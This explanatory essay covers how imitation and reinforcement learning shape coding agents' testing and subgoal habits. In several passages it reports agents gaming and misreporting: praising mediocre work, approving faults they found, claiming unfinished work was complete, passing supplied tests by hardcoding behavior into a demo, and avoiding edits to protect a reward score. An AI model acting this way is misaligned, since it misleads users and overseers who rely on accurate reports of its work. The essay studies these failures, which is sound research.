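A test can confirm a repair only if the agent is willing to accept a failing result. The Anthropic developer who built the system with a planner, generator and evaluator found that agents tended to praise their own work confidently even when it was plainly mediocre. The problem was worst in visual design, where no test can determine whether the work is good, but agents also showed poor judgment on tasks with verifiable results.

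Giving the evaluation to a separate agent didn't solve this immediately. In early runs, Claude found real faults, then reasoned that they weren't serious and approved the work. It also tested superficially, without trying unusual cases, so it missed subtler bugs. Over several rounds, the developer searched the evaluator's logs for judgments to disagree with and rewrote its prompt. This was much easier than making the generator critical of its own work. The finished evaluator clicked through the program like a user and checked it against detailed criteria, including 27 for the game maker's level editor.

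Agents also overrate their work outside this developer's projects. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) tested agents on engineering simulations, and some passed their own checks but failed the independent evaluation. In *AgentSWE* (2026), coding agents asked to build other agents claimed to have completed work that their own records showed was unfinished. In such cases the agent already had evidence of the problem, so another test would not necessarily have helped.

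The value of a separate evaluator depended on the model. With Opus 4.5, the builds were near the limit of what the generator could do alone, and the evaluator caught important problems throughout. Opus 4.6 could handle many of the same tasks reliably, and for those the Anthropic developer considered the evaluator unnecessary overhead. The evaluator still helped with the music program, where the generator had built a record button that switched on and off but never captured sound.

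## How imitation and reinforcement produce these behaviors

Agents that check their work usually learned to do so in two stages. The model first learns the form of plans and tests by predicting text that people and other models wrote. Reinforcement learning then makes these behaviors more or less frequent, depending on how the attempts that contain them turn out. Because both stages shape the finished agent, the useful evidence comes from experiments that measured a model before and after one of them.

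### What there is to copy

In public code projects, bug reports often list the steps that reproduce the fault, and the version history may show a failing test followed by the change that makes it pass. To predict this material well, a model must learn that reproducing a bug tends to come before fixing it. Rush reports in *A technical report on Composer 2* that making Cursor's model better at predicting text also improved its performance after reinforcement learning. This finding is about performance in general, not tests or plans in particular.

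Training on demonstration trajectories teaches the behavior more directly. In *SWE-Master*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) had two existing models attempt thousands of bug reports, between three and twelve times each. These teacher models could write and run tests and use the results to revise their repairs. The researchers discarded failed attempts, very long ones and those with malformed tool calls, and dropped any bug that the teachers always or never solved. They then trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B to reproduce the teachers' reasoning and tool calls. The trained model solved 57.8% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 6.2% for the original model in a different harness. Reinforcement learning added only 3.6 points.

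Fine-tuning on teachers' attempts trains the student to reproduce a test script as text, with the same training signal whether or not the script caught an error. Discarding failed attempts adds some selection by results, so if the teachers' tests helped, attempts with tests will make up a larger share of those that remain. But this filter doesn't remove a useless step that a teacher takes in every attempt, so the student learns that step too.

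*Data Recipes for Agentic Models* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) compared five teacher models on the same mix of tasks. GPT-5.3-Codex was the strongest on their benchmarks but the worst teacher. Its student solved 21.7% of a 100-bug sample, against 28.0% for the student of GLM 4.7, an older and weaker model. Of three ways to filter the demonstrations, keeping only those with at least five turns worked best, even with the total amount of text held equal. Developers who filter this way will select long, step-by-step demonstrations, which probably contain more planning and checking than short ones, though Raoof and colleagues didn't count either.

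### Habits that have to come first

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already does some of the time, so if none of its attempts includes a check, training cannot reinforce checking.

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) used identical reinforcement learning to train two small models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown, an arithmetic game in which the player combines a set of numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started out poor at the game, but Qwen reached about 60% accuracy and Llama only about 30%.

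Gandhi and colleagues looked for four behaviors in the written reasoning of Qwen and Llama: checking a result (verification), giving up on a failing approach (backtracking), proposing an intermediate step (subgoal setting), and working backward from the target. Qwen showed all four more often than Llama before any reinforcement learning. To test whether this was why Qwen improved more with reinforcement learning, the researchers first fine-tuned Llama on examples that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written to display the behaviors. With reinforcement learning, Llama then improved as much as Qwen. Fine-tuning on placeholder text of the same length didn't help, so longer reasoning alone was not the reason.

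Examples with wrong answers worked just as well as examples with right ones, as long as they displayed the behaviors, so Llama was learning a way of working. It could also learn this from ordinary text. When Gandhi and colleagues continued Llama's pretraining on math web pages they had filtered for these behaviors, it again caught up with Qwen.

More surprisingly, reinforcement learning reduced subgoal setting in models that had learned all four behaviors from examples. It also reduced working backward, but increased verification and backtracking. Subgoal setting persisted when the examples paired it only with backtracking. Perhaps stating an intermediate number adds little in a short puzzle once a model is good at trying combinations and checking them. If so, whether reinforcement keeps a behavior depends partly on what else the model can do.

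However, the measurements count only what the models write. Early in training, Qwen wrote remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later it tried one solution after another until one worked, without commenting on them. It was apparently still checking its work without writing the checks down, and the same could be true of subgoals. Similarly, the lack of a to-do list in a Claude Code session doesn't show that the model has no subgoals. The models measured were also very small, and they solved puzzles in one stretch of reasoning, with no tools and no long task to keep track of.

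### Learning to write a test that works

Among studies of tests, ExecCritic separates the two stages most clearly. Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B solely to write a test from a bug report.

The original model wrote a valid test (one that fails before the official repair and passes after it) for 22.2% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified. Fine-tuning on 5,000 trajectories from a stronger model raised this to 39.6%, and doubling the number of trajectories did not raise it further. After 200 steps of reinforcement learning, the rate was 62.2%, compared with 73.4% for the stronger model.

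Tao and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning taught the model how to navigate a project, where its tests belong and how to submit them. But fine-tuning shows the student model only its teacher's actions, and the student makes mistakes that the teacher doesn't. Reinforcement learning can correct those mistakes because it scores the student's own tests. In their setup, invalid tests scored 0, valid tests scored 0.2, and valid tests that also distinguished correct repairs from incorrect ones scored up to 1.0. The score was halved if an attempt took over eight turns more than the shortest one at the same level, which gave the model an incentive to be brief.

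Without the demonstrations, the reward during reinforcement learning stayed low and erratic, probably because most attempts received no reward and the algorithm had few successes to learn from. Llama had the same problem with Countdown.

Demonstrations that give similar results after fine-tuning can also differ in how well they prepare a model for reinforcement learning. A model fine-tuned on trajectories from GPT-5.6 Sol with the reasoning left out wrote valid tests for 35.4% of bugs, not far below the 39.6% for the model whose demonstrations included reasoning. But reinforcement learning then raised the 35.4% only to 36.2%. Seeing why the teacher wrote each test may have helped the other model adapt, although the demonstrations also came from different teachers.

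Tao and colleagues rewarded the test itself, but most coding agents learn from an outcome reward, which reinforces a test only if the repair passes. The experiment shows how much reinforcement can teach a model about writing tests, but it doesn't measure how much a model learns when its tests aren't graded.

Tao and colleagues also trained a separate agent to repair the code using test feedback, and the reward affected how much the agent relied on that feedback. A repair that was right the first time received a reward of 1.5, and one that needed revision received 1.0. Without the extra 0.5, the agent's first patches solved 66.4% of the bugs instead of 68.3%, apparently because an agent that can count on a test to catch its mistakes has less reason to avoid them.

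### How credit reaches a test

With an outcome reward, the algorithm has to turn one score for a whole attempt into changes to thousands of actions. The basic policy-gradient formula does this as follows:

∇J = E[ A · Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ) ]

J is the expected reward, and ∇J is the direction in which to change the model's weights to increase J. π(aₜ | hₜ) is the probability that the model takes action aₜ after the history hₜ, so ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ) is the direction in which to change the weights to make that action more likely. A is the advantage, which is the attempt's reward minus a baseline such as the average reward of other attempts at the same task. E is the average over attempts.

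The advantage is the same for every step in an attempt, so it has no subscript t. Opening a file, writing a test, misreading the output and fixing the bug all get the same number, which is positive if the attempt did better than average and negative if it did worse. Song and colleagues used a version of this formula, as did Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026) in *LEGO-RL*, a system for training agents inside the harnesses they will later use.

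Suppose the invoice agent makes eight attempts at its bug. It writes its own tests in five attempts, four of which pass the hidden tests. One of the three attempts without its own tests also passes. The average reward is 5/8, or 0.625, so each passing attempt has an advantage of +0.375 and each failing attempt has an advantage of −0.625.

| | Passed | Failed | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
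| Five attempts with tests | 4 × (+0.375) | 1 × (−0.625) | +0.175 |
| Three attempts without tests | 1 × (+0.375) | 2 × (−0.625) | −0.292 |

The update therefore makes writing tests more likely. Published systems differ in the details, but their updates have the same effect. Song and colleagues compare each attempt with only the other seven, which changes the averages to +0.200 and −0.333. Du and colleagues also divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which moves both numbers further from zero.

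We can estimate how strongly reinforcement favors testing by modeling the decision to test as a single choice with probability p, set by one adjustable number through the logistic function. With a step size of 1, reinforcement changes that number on average by p(1 − p) times the difference between the success rates with and without testing. Here that is 0.625 × 0.375 × (0.80 − 0.33), or about 0.11, which would raise the probability of testing from 62.5% to about 65%.

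This calculation doesn't depend on why the agent wrote a test. Testing becomes more frequent whether the agent judged its patch risky, copied a demonstration or reacted to the words "bug report". But the update acts on whatever made the test likely. Reinforcement will tend to strengthen the influence of the model's risk estimate if that led it to write tests, or of a cue in the prompt if that triggered them. An increase in testing during training is compatible with either explanation.

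### Steps that earn nothing and cost nothing

Reinforcement learning rewards every action in a successful attempt, including useless steps, but over many attempts the effect on useless steps cancels out.

Suppose an agent writes a changelog entry in four of eight attempts, and the entry has no effect on whether an attempt passes. By chance, three of those four attempts pass, and only two of the other four do. Attempts with the entry then get an average advantage of +0.125, and those without it get −0.125. In the next group, chance may produce the opposite result. Because the entry doesn't affect success, the expected change in how often the agent writes one is zero, and the frequency drifts around the level that imitation produced.

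To get a consistent push from reinforcement, a behavior has to raise the chance of reward, not just accompany it. For example, the agent may usually write the entry after it has found the bug, when the attempt is likely to pass anyway. Writing the entry then gets plenty of positive credit, but so does skipping it after finding the bug. Skipping is rarer, but the formula gives each rare choice a proportionally larger push, so the two balance. If imitation has left the agent writing an entry in every attempt, reinforcement has no alternative to compare it with, and the entry can persist indefinitely.

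Most habits that training strongly reinforces probably helped on the training tasks. They become a problem when the agent carries them over to tasks where they don't help, and several features of training make this more likely.

One is that the outcome reward usually doesn't include a penalty for the extra steps a test takes. In the earlier calculation, that penalty was the only reason to test a risky patch but not a safe one. Without it, testing both patches earns the most reward. The indiscriminate testing that Lin observed could therefore be a response to what training rewarded rather than a failure to respond to usefulness.

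Easy tasks don't correct this, because when all eight attempts pass, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing about which steps were unnecessary. In one of Du and colleagues' runs, the share of groups in which every attempt got the same reward rose from 44.7% to 51.4% as the model improved. Developers also filter out such tasks in advance because they waste computation. Du and colleagues kept only tasks that another model had solved one to three times in four attempts. An agent trained mostly on bugs it sometimes fails to fix gets little practice at leaving out unnecessary tests.

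Writing tests can lower an agent's reward when its attempts can run out of time. Song and colleagues found that early in reinforcement learning, their agent sometimes got stuck writing and changing tests without ever submitting its patch. About 20% of attempts hit a limit and received no reward, even though 24.3% of those had fixed the bug. Some of the agent's tests were so strict that they blocked its own correct repairs. Average reward fell, and training eventually collapsed. The researchers solved this by submitting the patch automatically when time ran out and giving half credit if it worked.

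Training rewards and penalizes some behaviors by accident. One common version of the formula divides each attempt's total by its length, so padding a failed attempt reduces the penalty on each word. Song and colleagues removed this division for that reason. In a case Cursor describes, part of its model's reward depended on the edits it made, and the model learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because code it never wrote couldn't lower its score. This would have looked like carefulness to a user. Cursor changed the reward after noticing that the model was making fewer and fewer edits. Rewards for intermediate milestones, such as reproducing the bug, target particular steps deliberately, but they can go wrong in similar ways.

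### Before and after reinforcement

Two studies counted checking behavior in coding agents at the start and end of reinforcement learning. Both gave a single pass-or-fail reward per attempt. Du and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on 2,699 bug-fixing tasks and scanned 420 trajectories from each end of the run. In *CodeMidas*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) trained MiMo-V2.5 on 5,545 tasks that asked the agent to rebuild working features the researchers had removed from open-source projects.

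| Study | Behavior | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Runs the test suite | 85.0% | 93.6% |
| Du and colleagues | Reproduces the failure before editing | 6.7% | 11.2% |
| Du and colleagues | Rereads a file it has edited | 73.6% | 98.1% |
| Du and colleagues | Solves the task despite a failed command | 63.9% | 66.8% |
| Ye and colleagues | Different checks run after the last edit | 2.03 | 2.53 |
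| Ye and colleagues | Different searches and file reads before the first edit | 27.2 | 40.1 |

Every measure rose, and so did success rates. For instance, Du and colleagues' agent improved from 64.0% to 70.4% on SWE-bench Verified. But its attempts also became 78% longer, from 46.6 to 83.1 turns, and a longer attempt has more chances to include any given behavior.

By a rough calculation, if the agent's chance of running the test suite on any one turn had stayed the same, the extra turns alone would have raised the share of attempts with a test run from 85% to about 97%, more than the actual increase. On the same assumption, reproduction before editing would have risen from 6.7% to about 12%, close to the observed 11.2%. Only rereading edited files rose clearly more than expected, to 98.1% instead of about 91%. This is only a guide, because turns aren't independent and most of the extra ones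 may have come after the first edit. Still, reinforcement may have done more to make the agent work longer than to make it favor testing.

Persistence also had a downside. On the benchmark tasks, the share of attempts in which the agent repeated itself until its budget ran out rose from 1.6% to 5.4%.

Ye and colleagues counted each different check once, so an agent couldn't raise its score by rerunning the same one. Outside the training tasks, the average number of checks after the last edit rose from 0.80 to 0.96 on SWE-bench Pro, but only from 0.93 to 0.99 on a benchmark of writing whole programs. On Terminal-Bench, which consists of command-line work, it rose from 2.01 to 2.61, a slightly larger increase than on the training tasks.

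They also compared attempts at the same task by the same version of the model. Attempts in which the agent wrote and ran its own checks passed 4.2 percentage points more often than attempts without them (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 6.6). This is better evidence than a comparison across tasks or models, because differences in task difficulty or model ability can't explain the result. But the checks may not have caused the whole difference, since an attempt that is going well may leave more room for checking.

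A gap of 4.2 points is also much smaller than the 47 points in the invoice example. In one group of eight attempts, chance alone would typically move the gap by about 35 points. But a training run includes thousands of groups, so even a small real benefit can add up to a lasting change in behavior.

Raoof and colleagues provide evidence that the habits an agent learns through reinforcement depend on the tasks it trains on. They trained the same fine-tuned model in two separate runs with the same settings, one on short programming puzzles that each called for a single function and the other on varied freelance-style jobs that another model graded. After training on the puzzles, the agent made 31% more tool calls and used 81% more self-correcting phrases. After training on the freelance jobs, it made 8% fewer tool calls and used 59% fewer self-correcting phrases.

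The contrast is probably less clear than it looks. The same starting model averaged 0.63 self-corrections per attempt in the first comparison and 19.7 in the second, so the researchers must have measured the two runs on different tasks. They also didn't count tests. Even so, the result is strong evidence against the claim that reinforcement learning always produces more checking. Raoof and colleagues think the puzzles encouraged thoroughness because their reward was hard to improve otherwise. Later in that run, the agent became so thorough that about 80% of attempts timed out, and the reward collapsed.

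Cursor reports in *Composer* that its coding model learned to write and run unit tests "on its own" during reinforcement learning. Cursor also rewarded efficient tool use, which makes it a little more likely that the tests were useful. But it doesn't report how often the model wrote tests or name the model it started from, so we can't tell whether testing appeared during training or only became more common.

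The other models had almost certainly been trained on examples of agents at work before these experiments began. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B was already running the test suite in 85% of attempts, and MiMo-V2.5 could solve 63.7% of Terminal-Bench. Song and colleagues supplied demonstrations themselves, as did Raoof and colleagues. Raoof and colleagues came closest to a fresh start when they applied reinforcement learning to Qwen3-8B without demonstrations. Its success rate on the 100-bug sample fell from 5.3% to 1.0%, while the version that had first learned from demonstrations improved from 23.7% to 35.7%. These studies show reinforcement learning adjusting a model's existing practice of testing, but none shows it creating that practice.

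### From office work to software

Ritchie and colleagues offer evidence that training can teach an agent something broader than a routine. Training on their 363 office tasks, none of which involved software engineering, raised a model's success rate on SWE-bench Pro by 5.8 percentage points and nearly doubled the share of its runs that included a formal test.

They explain the result in terms of what they call goal-directed execution, the ability to stay on track through a long task. Its four parts are working out the right immediate target from the larger goal, gathering and keeping the necessary information, keeping track of the larger requirements while dealing with details, and finding evidence that the task is really finished.

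Their examples show what each part adds. In a marketing task, the original model inverted a conversion rate and got results above 100%. It flagged this as strange but carried on, whereas the trained model calculated the rate correctly. In a scheduling task where every course had to be at second-year level, the original model ruled out a first-year statistics course but later chose it to fix an overloaded semester. The trained model moved a different course instead. In a software task, both models had to rewrite a component that other code depended on. The original model checked that the new functions existed, while the trained model also searched for code that still used the old ones.

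A habit of running more tests couldn't explain the first two examples, and in the third the trained model chose a better check. But Ritchie and colleagues took their examples from 103 tasks that the original model had failed and the trained model had passed, including 77 from SWE-bench Pro. The net gain on that benchmark was about 42 of 731 tasks, so the trained model must also have failed about 35 that the original had solved. A split of 77 to 35 is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the 35 failures might include cases where the trained model lost track of its goal, which can't be found by analyzing only successes.

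The averages over all 731 tasks avoid this problem. The trained model ran its first test earlier and more often kept editing after a test had passed (12.9% of runs, up from 5.9%). It also reread less, and its patches added an average of 112 lines, down from 416. A portable checking habit would explain the testing but not the smaller patches. A general skill at handling goals would explain all of these changes, but several separate habits, such as reading things once, editing little and testing early, would too. The averages can't show which explanation is right.

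They also don't show how much of the gain came from the testing. The share of runs with a formal test rose by 36 points, while the success rate rose by about 6, so most of the additional testing can't have turned a failure into a success.

The model may have learned such habits by imitation. Before reinforcement learning, it imitated trajectories from Kimi K2.6. Another Kimi model, K2 Thinking, was one of the most frequent test writers in Chen and colleagues' comparison. The office trajectories contained no software tests, but they may well have contained a lot of checking. Ritchie and colleagues compared only the original model with the fully trained one, so the change could come from imitation, reinforcement or both. Measuring the model between the two stages would help separate their effects.

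The reward may have favored checking too, because it gave partial credit. If a task has ten criteria, a check that helps the agent meet one it would have missed adds 0.1 to the reward, even when the attempt fails overall. Under a pass-or-fail reward, the same check would add nothing unless the agent also met the other nine criteria.

Ritchie and colleagues propose that the training transferred because of the tasks' length and structure, but they didn't test this by training another copy of the model on short office tasks. Raoof and colleagues' results give a reason to doubt it, since training on puzzles that involved single functions and no files to explore made their agent more thorough and more successful in large projects. Those puzzles did involve programming, though, so their training was more similar to the work it transferred to than Ritchie and colleagues' was.

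Transfer is also far from automatic. Du and colleagues compared KAT-Coder-V2.5-Dev, a coding model from another team, with the model it was trained from. It solved 3.4 points more of SWE-bench Verified in the Claude Code harness, but 0.4 points less on the same bugs in OpenHands. The finding that office training carries over to software therefore needs to be repeated before anyone relies on it much, especially since it comes from one model and one training run. All four authors work at Surge AI, which sells training data to AI developers and would benefit if expensive long tasks proved especially valuable.

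## How a subgoal can displace the task it was meant to serve

An agent can keep working on a subgoal that no longer helps with its task. Sometimes the agent has a false belief about what the task requires, such as which changes will fix a bug. Training can also be the cause, if a step led to reward so reliably that the model now pursues the step for its own sake. The agent's actions may look the same in both cases, but correcting its belief should make it drop the subgoal only if the belief was the cause.

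### Trapped by a wrong test

Suppose the invoice agent wrongly assumes that the exported file has a header row, so its test requires 251 rows for 250 invoices. The agent then correctly fixes the export by rounding the page count up, but the test fails because the file has 250 rows. If the agent trusts the test, it will discard the fix and try something else. It can now pass the test only by breaking the export again, even though the test was meant to help repair it.

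The standard plan raised success rates overall, but each model solved some bugs only without it, and Liu and colleagues found cases like this among them. Many of the bugs were in this group by luck. When the researchers repeated the runs, the number that were still solvable only without the plan fell from 34 to 4 for GPT-5 mini, from 28 to 16 for Devstral-small, from 23 to 4 for DeepSeek-V3 and from 11 to 7 for DeepSeek-R1.

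In those trajectories, the researchers saw the same pattern in all four models. With the plan, the agent wrote an incorrect reproduction test, then kept changing the patch and failing the test. The same model skipped the test and wrote a correct patch when it didn't have the plan. Some bugs also became solvable when the researchers removed only the reproduction phase, mainly because the agent no longer got stuck on an incorrect test.

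Liu and colleagues suspect that the models may have seen some of these repairs during training. If so, the agent could already produce the right patch but decided against submitting it because of its own test. The plan also required the test, so these cases don't show that agents get stuck on tests they choose to write.

An agent stuck on a failing test that it wrote should eventually doubt the test instead of the patch, and it should do so sooner if its tests are often wrong. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gives a rough idea of how often such tests are wrong. It had four models write test suites from a specification alone, then ran the suites on a correct human-written implementation and on wrong implementations of the same request.

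| Model | Suites that did not pass the correct implementation | Suites that failed a wrong implementation |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 44.1% | 13.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 64.5% | 68.5% |
| GPT-5.6 | 69.9% | 50.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 57.8% | 83.5% |

A failed test suite is evidence against the code only if wrong code fails more often than correct code. That is clearly true only for GLM-5.2, and even there a failure is weak evidence. If half of the implementations were wrong, a failed suite would raise the chance that a given one was wrong from 50% to 59%.

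These figures are imprecise because wrong implementations were available for only 7 to 20 projects per model. Some suites didn't run, and one bad test fails a whole suite. A single script that reproduces a known bug should be more reliable. Still, if three sensible patches have all failed a test the agent wrote, it has good reason to reread the test.

### Stopping when the test passes

A test that is too weak can also displace the task, because the agent stops working once the test passes. In *FeatureArc* (2026), agents added features to software in stages, and hidden tests graded each stage. The agents stopped when their own tests passed, but only 52.7% of the stages that ended this way passed the hidden tests. The share was 24.5% when the agent had failed the previous stage.

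Part of that drop probably comes from building on broken code. A fairer comparison uses attempts at the same stage of the same task, and it shows that the agent's own final test was only a weak sign of whether the work was finished. In 161 groups of such attempts, the hidden tests passed 52.9% of the time when the agent's final test had passed and 47.9% of the time when it had failed.

Unlike the trapped agents in Liu and colleagues' study, these agents usually dismissed a failing test. Because the gap was only five percentage points, ignoring a failure did little harm on average. But a passing test was an equally poor reason to stop, and the agents accepted it as one.

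Writing more tests might not help. Even tests that targeted every criterion missed what the specification asked for, perhaps because the agent that wrote them had misread it.

*Building to the Test* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which the researchers supplied the tests. The task was to build a software library, a set of functions for other programs to use. When the agent could run the tests, it passed them by putting the tested behavior directly into a throwaway demo, and either left the library unused or didn't write it. Without the tests, it built too little of the library. The tests therefore changed how the agent fell short, but they weren't the only reason it did.

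### False entries in a goal list

*Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on a family of models, describes an agent that played the video game Pokémon Blue. The harness replaced the agent's history with a summary every 100 turns. The agent also kept a list of primary, secondary and tertiary goals, and others such as contingency plans. Much of what it remembered about the game was therefore text it had written itself.

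At one point in the game, a thirsty guard blocks the way until the player brings a drink from a vending machine. In later remakes, the guard wants an item called Tea, which doesn't exist in the original. Gemini 2.5 Pro repeatedly concluded that it needed the Tea and spent many hours trying to find it.

Google calls a severe form of this problem "context poisoning". Once a false statement is in both the goals and the summary, the agent keeps rereading it, and an unsuccessful search doesn't remove it. The agent might then repeatedly enter and leave a house to see if a guard will move. Every 25 turns, a second copy of the model reviewed the game to catch such mistakes, but it read the same context and sometimes caused fixations itself. The harness's repeated to-do reminders had a similar effect, making Claude stick to an outdated list.

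The same agent's persistence helped it in another case. After losing to a powerful opponent, it spent over 24 hours training two Pokémon for a rematch, which it won. It was equally stubborn in searching for the Tea, and the main difference between the two efforts is that the Tea didn't exist.

For a second run, the developer told the agent to play as a newcomer and disregard what it knew about the game. This seems to have prevented several of the false beliefs, though it may also have deprived the agent of useful knowledge. The agent stopped looking for the Tea once it no longer relied on the false memory, which suggests that it had been looking for it only as a way past the guard. However, the two runs weren't a controlled comparison.

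### Keys that open nothing

The best-known example of training that turned a means into an end comes from a maze game. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a small neural network to play the game from screen pixels. The maze contains keys and chests. Opening a chest uses up one key, and the agent gets a reward for each chest it opens but none for collecting keys.

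In training, there were twice as many chests as keys, so the agent could use every key to open a chest. When tested in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless and the detour delayed its reward.

During training, "collect every key" and "collect the keys you need" led to the same moves, so both rules earned the same reward. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the simpler rule, collecting every key, was also easier to learn because the agent came across keys more often than it earned rewards.

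The experiment resembles a devaluation test, because a surplus makes extra keys worthless without changing how they look or how the agent picks them up. The agent kept collecting them, which it could have done either from a goal of owning keys or from a habit of approaching them. Occasionally, it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys it already had, which were shown in the corner of the screen. An agent that valued having keys would have no reason to do that, so a habit triggered by the sight of a key seems at least as likely.

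The network also started with no knowledge and received no instructions, whereas a language model was trained on text about what keys and tests are for, and its prompt states the task. The experiment shows that training on outcomes alone can have this effect, but it gives little evidence of how often this happens in coding agents.

### Paying for milestones

Developers sometimes reward intermediate steps directly, because an agent that rarely finishes a long task learns little if it is rewarded only for the outcome. In *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026) did this with a method called MiRA, which they used to train the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model to carry out tasks on websites.

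A larger model divided each task into subgoals. To create a coding project and add three members, for example, the agent had to open the new-project page, enter the name and settings, create the project, and add the members. A checker recorded when the agent completed each subgoal, and the researchers converted these records into a progress score between 0 and 1. With four subgoals, completing the second gives 0.5, and the steps toward the third get scores between 0.5 and 0.75. A separate network learned to predict this score, and the agent received extra reward when the prediction rose.

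Gemma's success rate on WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 web tasks, rose from 6.4% to 43.0%. Fine-tuning on demonstrations accounted for most of that gain, raising the rate to 30.9%. Reinforcement learning without the milestone reward reached about 35%, so the milestone reward added roughly eight percentage points.

The subgoals were a good but imperfect guide to success. Of the attempts that completed every subgoal, 79% succeeded at the task, and of the successful attempts, 60% had completed every subgoal. A large bonus for each subgoal would therefore have given some failed attempts every bonus and penalized some successful attempts that skipped subgoals.

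### A bonus worth more than finishing

In a simple example, an agent has a patch and can either submit it or write a test first. The patch is correct 50% of the time without a test and 80% with one, and a correct patch earns a reward of 1. Each step of delay multiplies later rewards by a discount factor γ of 0.9. Submitting at once is worth 0.5, and testing first is worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so the test is a useful subgoal.

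Now a developer adds a bonus of 0.3 each time the agent writes a test. The agent can write a test, delete it and write it again indefinitely. It then collects 0.3 every second step, for a discounted total of 0.3/(1 − 0.9²), or about 1.58. Writing one test and submitting is worth only 1.02, so the best policy never submits.

Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 how to add rewards without causing this problem. The developer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which can represent progress. The extra reward for moving from state s to state s′ is then

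γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The agent gains a state's potential as extra reward when it enters the state and loses it when it leaves. As long as the final state has a potential of zero, these terms cancel over a whole attempt, except for the potential of the starting state, which no action can change. The extra reward therefore shifts the value of every policy by the same amount and doesn't change which policy is best.

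In the example, let the potential be 0.3 when a test exists and 0 otherwise. Writing the test earns 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. Deleting it one step later loses 0.3, which is also 0.27 after discounting, so the loop of writing and deleting now earns nothing overall.

| What the agent does | No bonus | 0.3 per test written | Potential-based reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submits at once | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
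| Writes a test, then submits | 0.72 | 1.02 | 0.72 |
| Writes and deletes tests forever | 0 | 1.58 | 0 |

Giving the bonus only once per task would also end the loop, but it would still encourage unnecessary tests. If the patch is 95% likely to be right with or without a test, submitting at once is worth 0.95 and testing first is worth 0.855. A single bonus of 0.3 raises the value of testing first to 1.155, so the agent gets more reward by testing a patch that doesn't need it. A potential-based reward doesn't change which option is better.

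MiRA's reward is close to the potential-based kind but doesn't quite qualify. It is

r′ = r + α[P(s′) − P(s)],

where r is the reward for completing the task, P is the predicted progress and α is 0.3. Progress that the agent undoes is subtracted again, so a loop earns very little. But the formula leaves out γ, and P keeps changing during training because the network goes on learning. Wang, Gooding and colleagues acknowledge that their method departs from the classical version. They also write that the milestones don't change what the agent is ultimately optimizing for, which the 1999 result doesn't guarantee for their formula.

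The small size of the milestone rewards provides some protection, though. P stays between 0 and 1, so for any fixed version of P, the milestone rewards in one attempt total at most 0.3, while completing the task earns 1. The researchers chose α partly to keep the milestone rewards from overwhelming the reward for completing the task. They also suggest phasing out the milestones as training progresses.

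*Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses an ordinary bonus instead. Its method, BEACON, gives a fixed reward for each milestone, such as picking up an object, and assigns more of the credit to the actions just before the milestone. It combines this with a signal for whether the whole task succeeded. A model with 1.5 billion parameters completed 91.4% of household tasks in ALFWorld when trained with both signals, and 72.8% with the whole-task signal alone.

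On ALFWorld, success fell to 23.4% with the milestone signal alone. Wang, Yan and colleagues explain that training then reinforced actions that reached a milestone even if they later caused the task to fail. On WebShop, an online shopping benchmark, removing the whole-task signal lowered success only from 75.6% to 67.9%, because reaching a milestone usually meant the agent was close to buying the right product. The researchers don't report whether the ALFWorld agent repeated milestones, as in the loop above, or reached each one once in a way that spoiled the next step.

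Rewards for to-do lists carry the same risk. A model can avoid Cursor's penalty for unfinished to-do items by doing the work, by ticking off items it hasn't done, or by writing shorter lists.

### When varied tasks don't correct the agent

Training on varied tasks should remove useless subgoals. If the agent sometimes trains in mazes with more keys than it needs, collecting them all should lower its reward, and it should learn to stop collecting the extras. Another of Langosco and colleagues' games provides good evidence for this. The agent had to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. It learned to run to the right and ignored the coin when the researchers moved it. Placing the coin at a random position in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

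But the tasks have to vary in whether the subgoal helps. The game already generated a new layout for every level, yet the coin was always at the end. Likewise, a coding agent trained on 10,000 different bugs won't learn when to skip a test if every bug needs one.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) proved in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* that training can also fail to remove a wrong goal when the tasks that expose it are too rare. Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1, and an agent pursues a substitute goal, such as collecting keys. The agent loses no reward on tasks where the substitute and the real goal call for the same behavior, and at most 1 on each of the others. If those other tasks make up 3% of training, its average loss is at most 0.03, so training that stops within 0.05 of the best possible score can leave the substitute goal in place.

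The theorem shows only that this can happen. In the paper's version of keys and chests, the agent kept overcollecting keys unless at least about 10% of the training levels had surplus keys. In a game where a mouse had to find cheese that usually lay on a dish, placing the cheese elsewhere in 1% of the training levels was enough to prevent the corresponding error.

A useless subgoal is even harder to remove if it does little harm. If collecting extra keys lowers the reward by only 0.2 on the tasks that expose it, those tasks could make up a quarter of training and the average reward would fall by only 0.05. An unnecessary test, like the changelog entries in the earlier example, may not lower an outcome reward at all, in which case no amount of variety in the training tasks will discourage it.

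Varied training also depends on a grader that can detect when the agent has missed the real goal. MiRA's agent got stuck less often than the fine-tuned model it started from (about 21%, down from 33%), but it ended tasks wrongly more often. Wang, Gooding and colleagues attribute this partly to the grading model, which often judged success by whether the agent had reached the right page, without verifying its answer.

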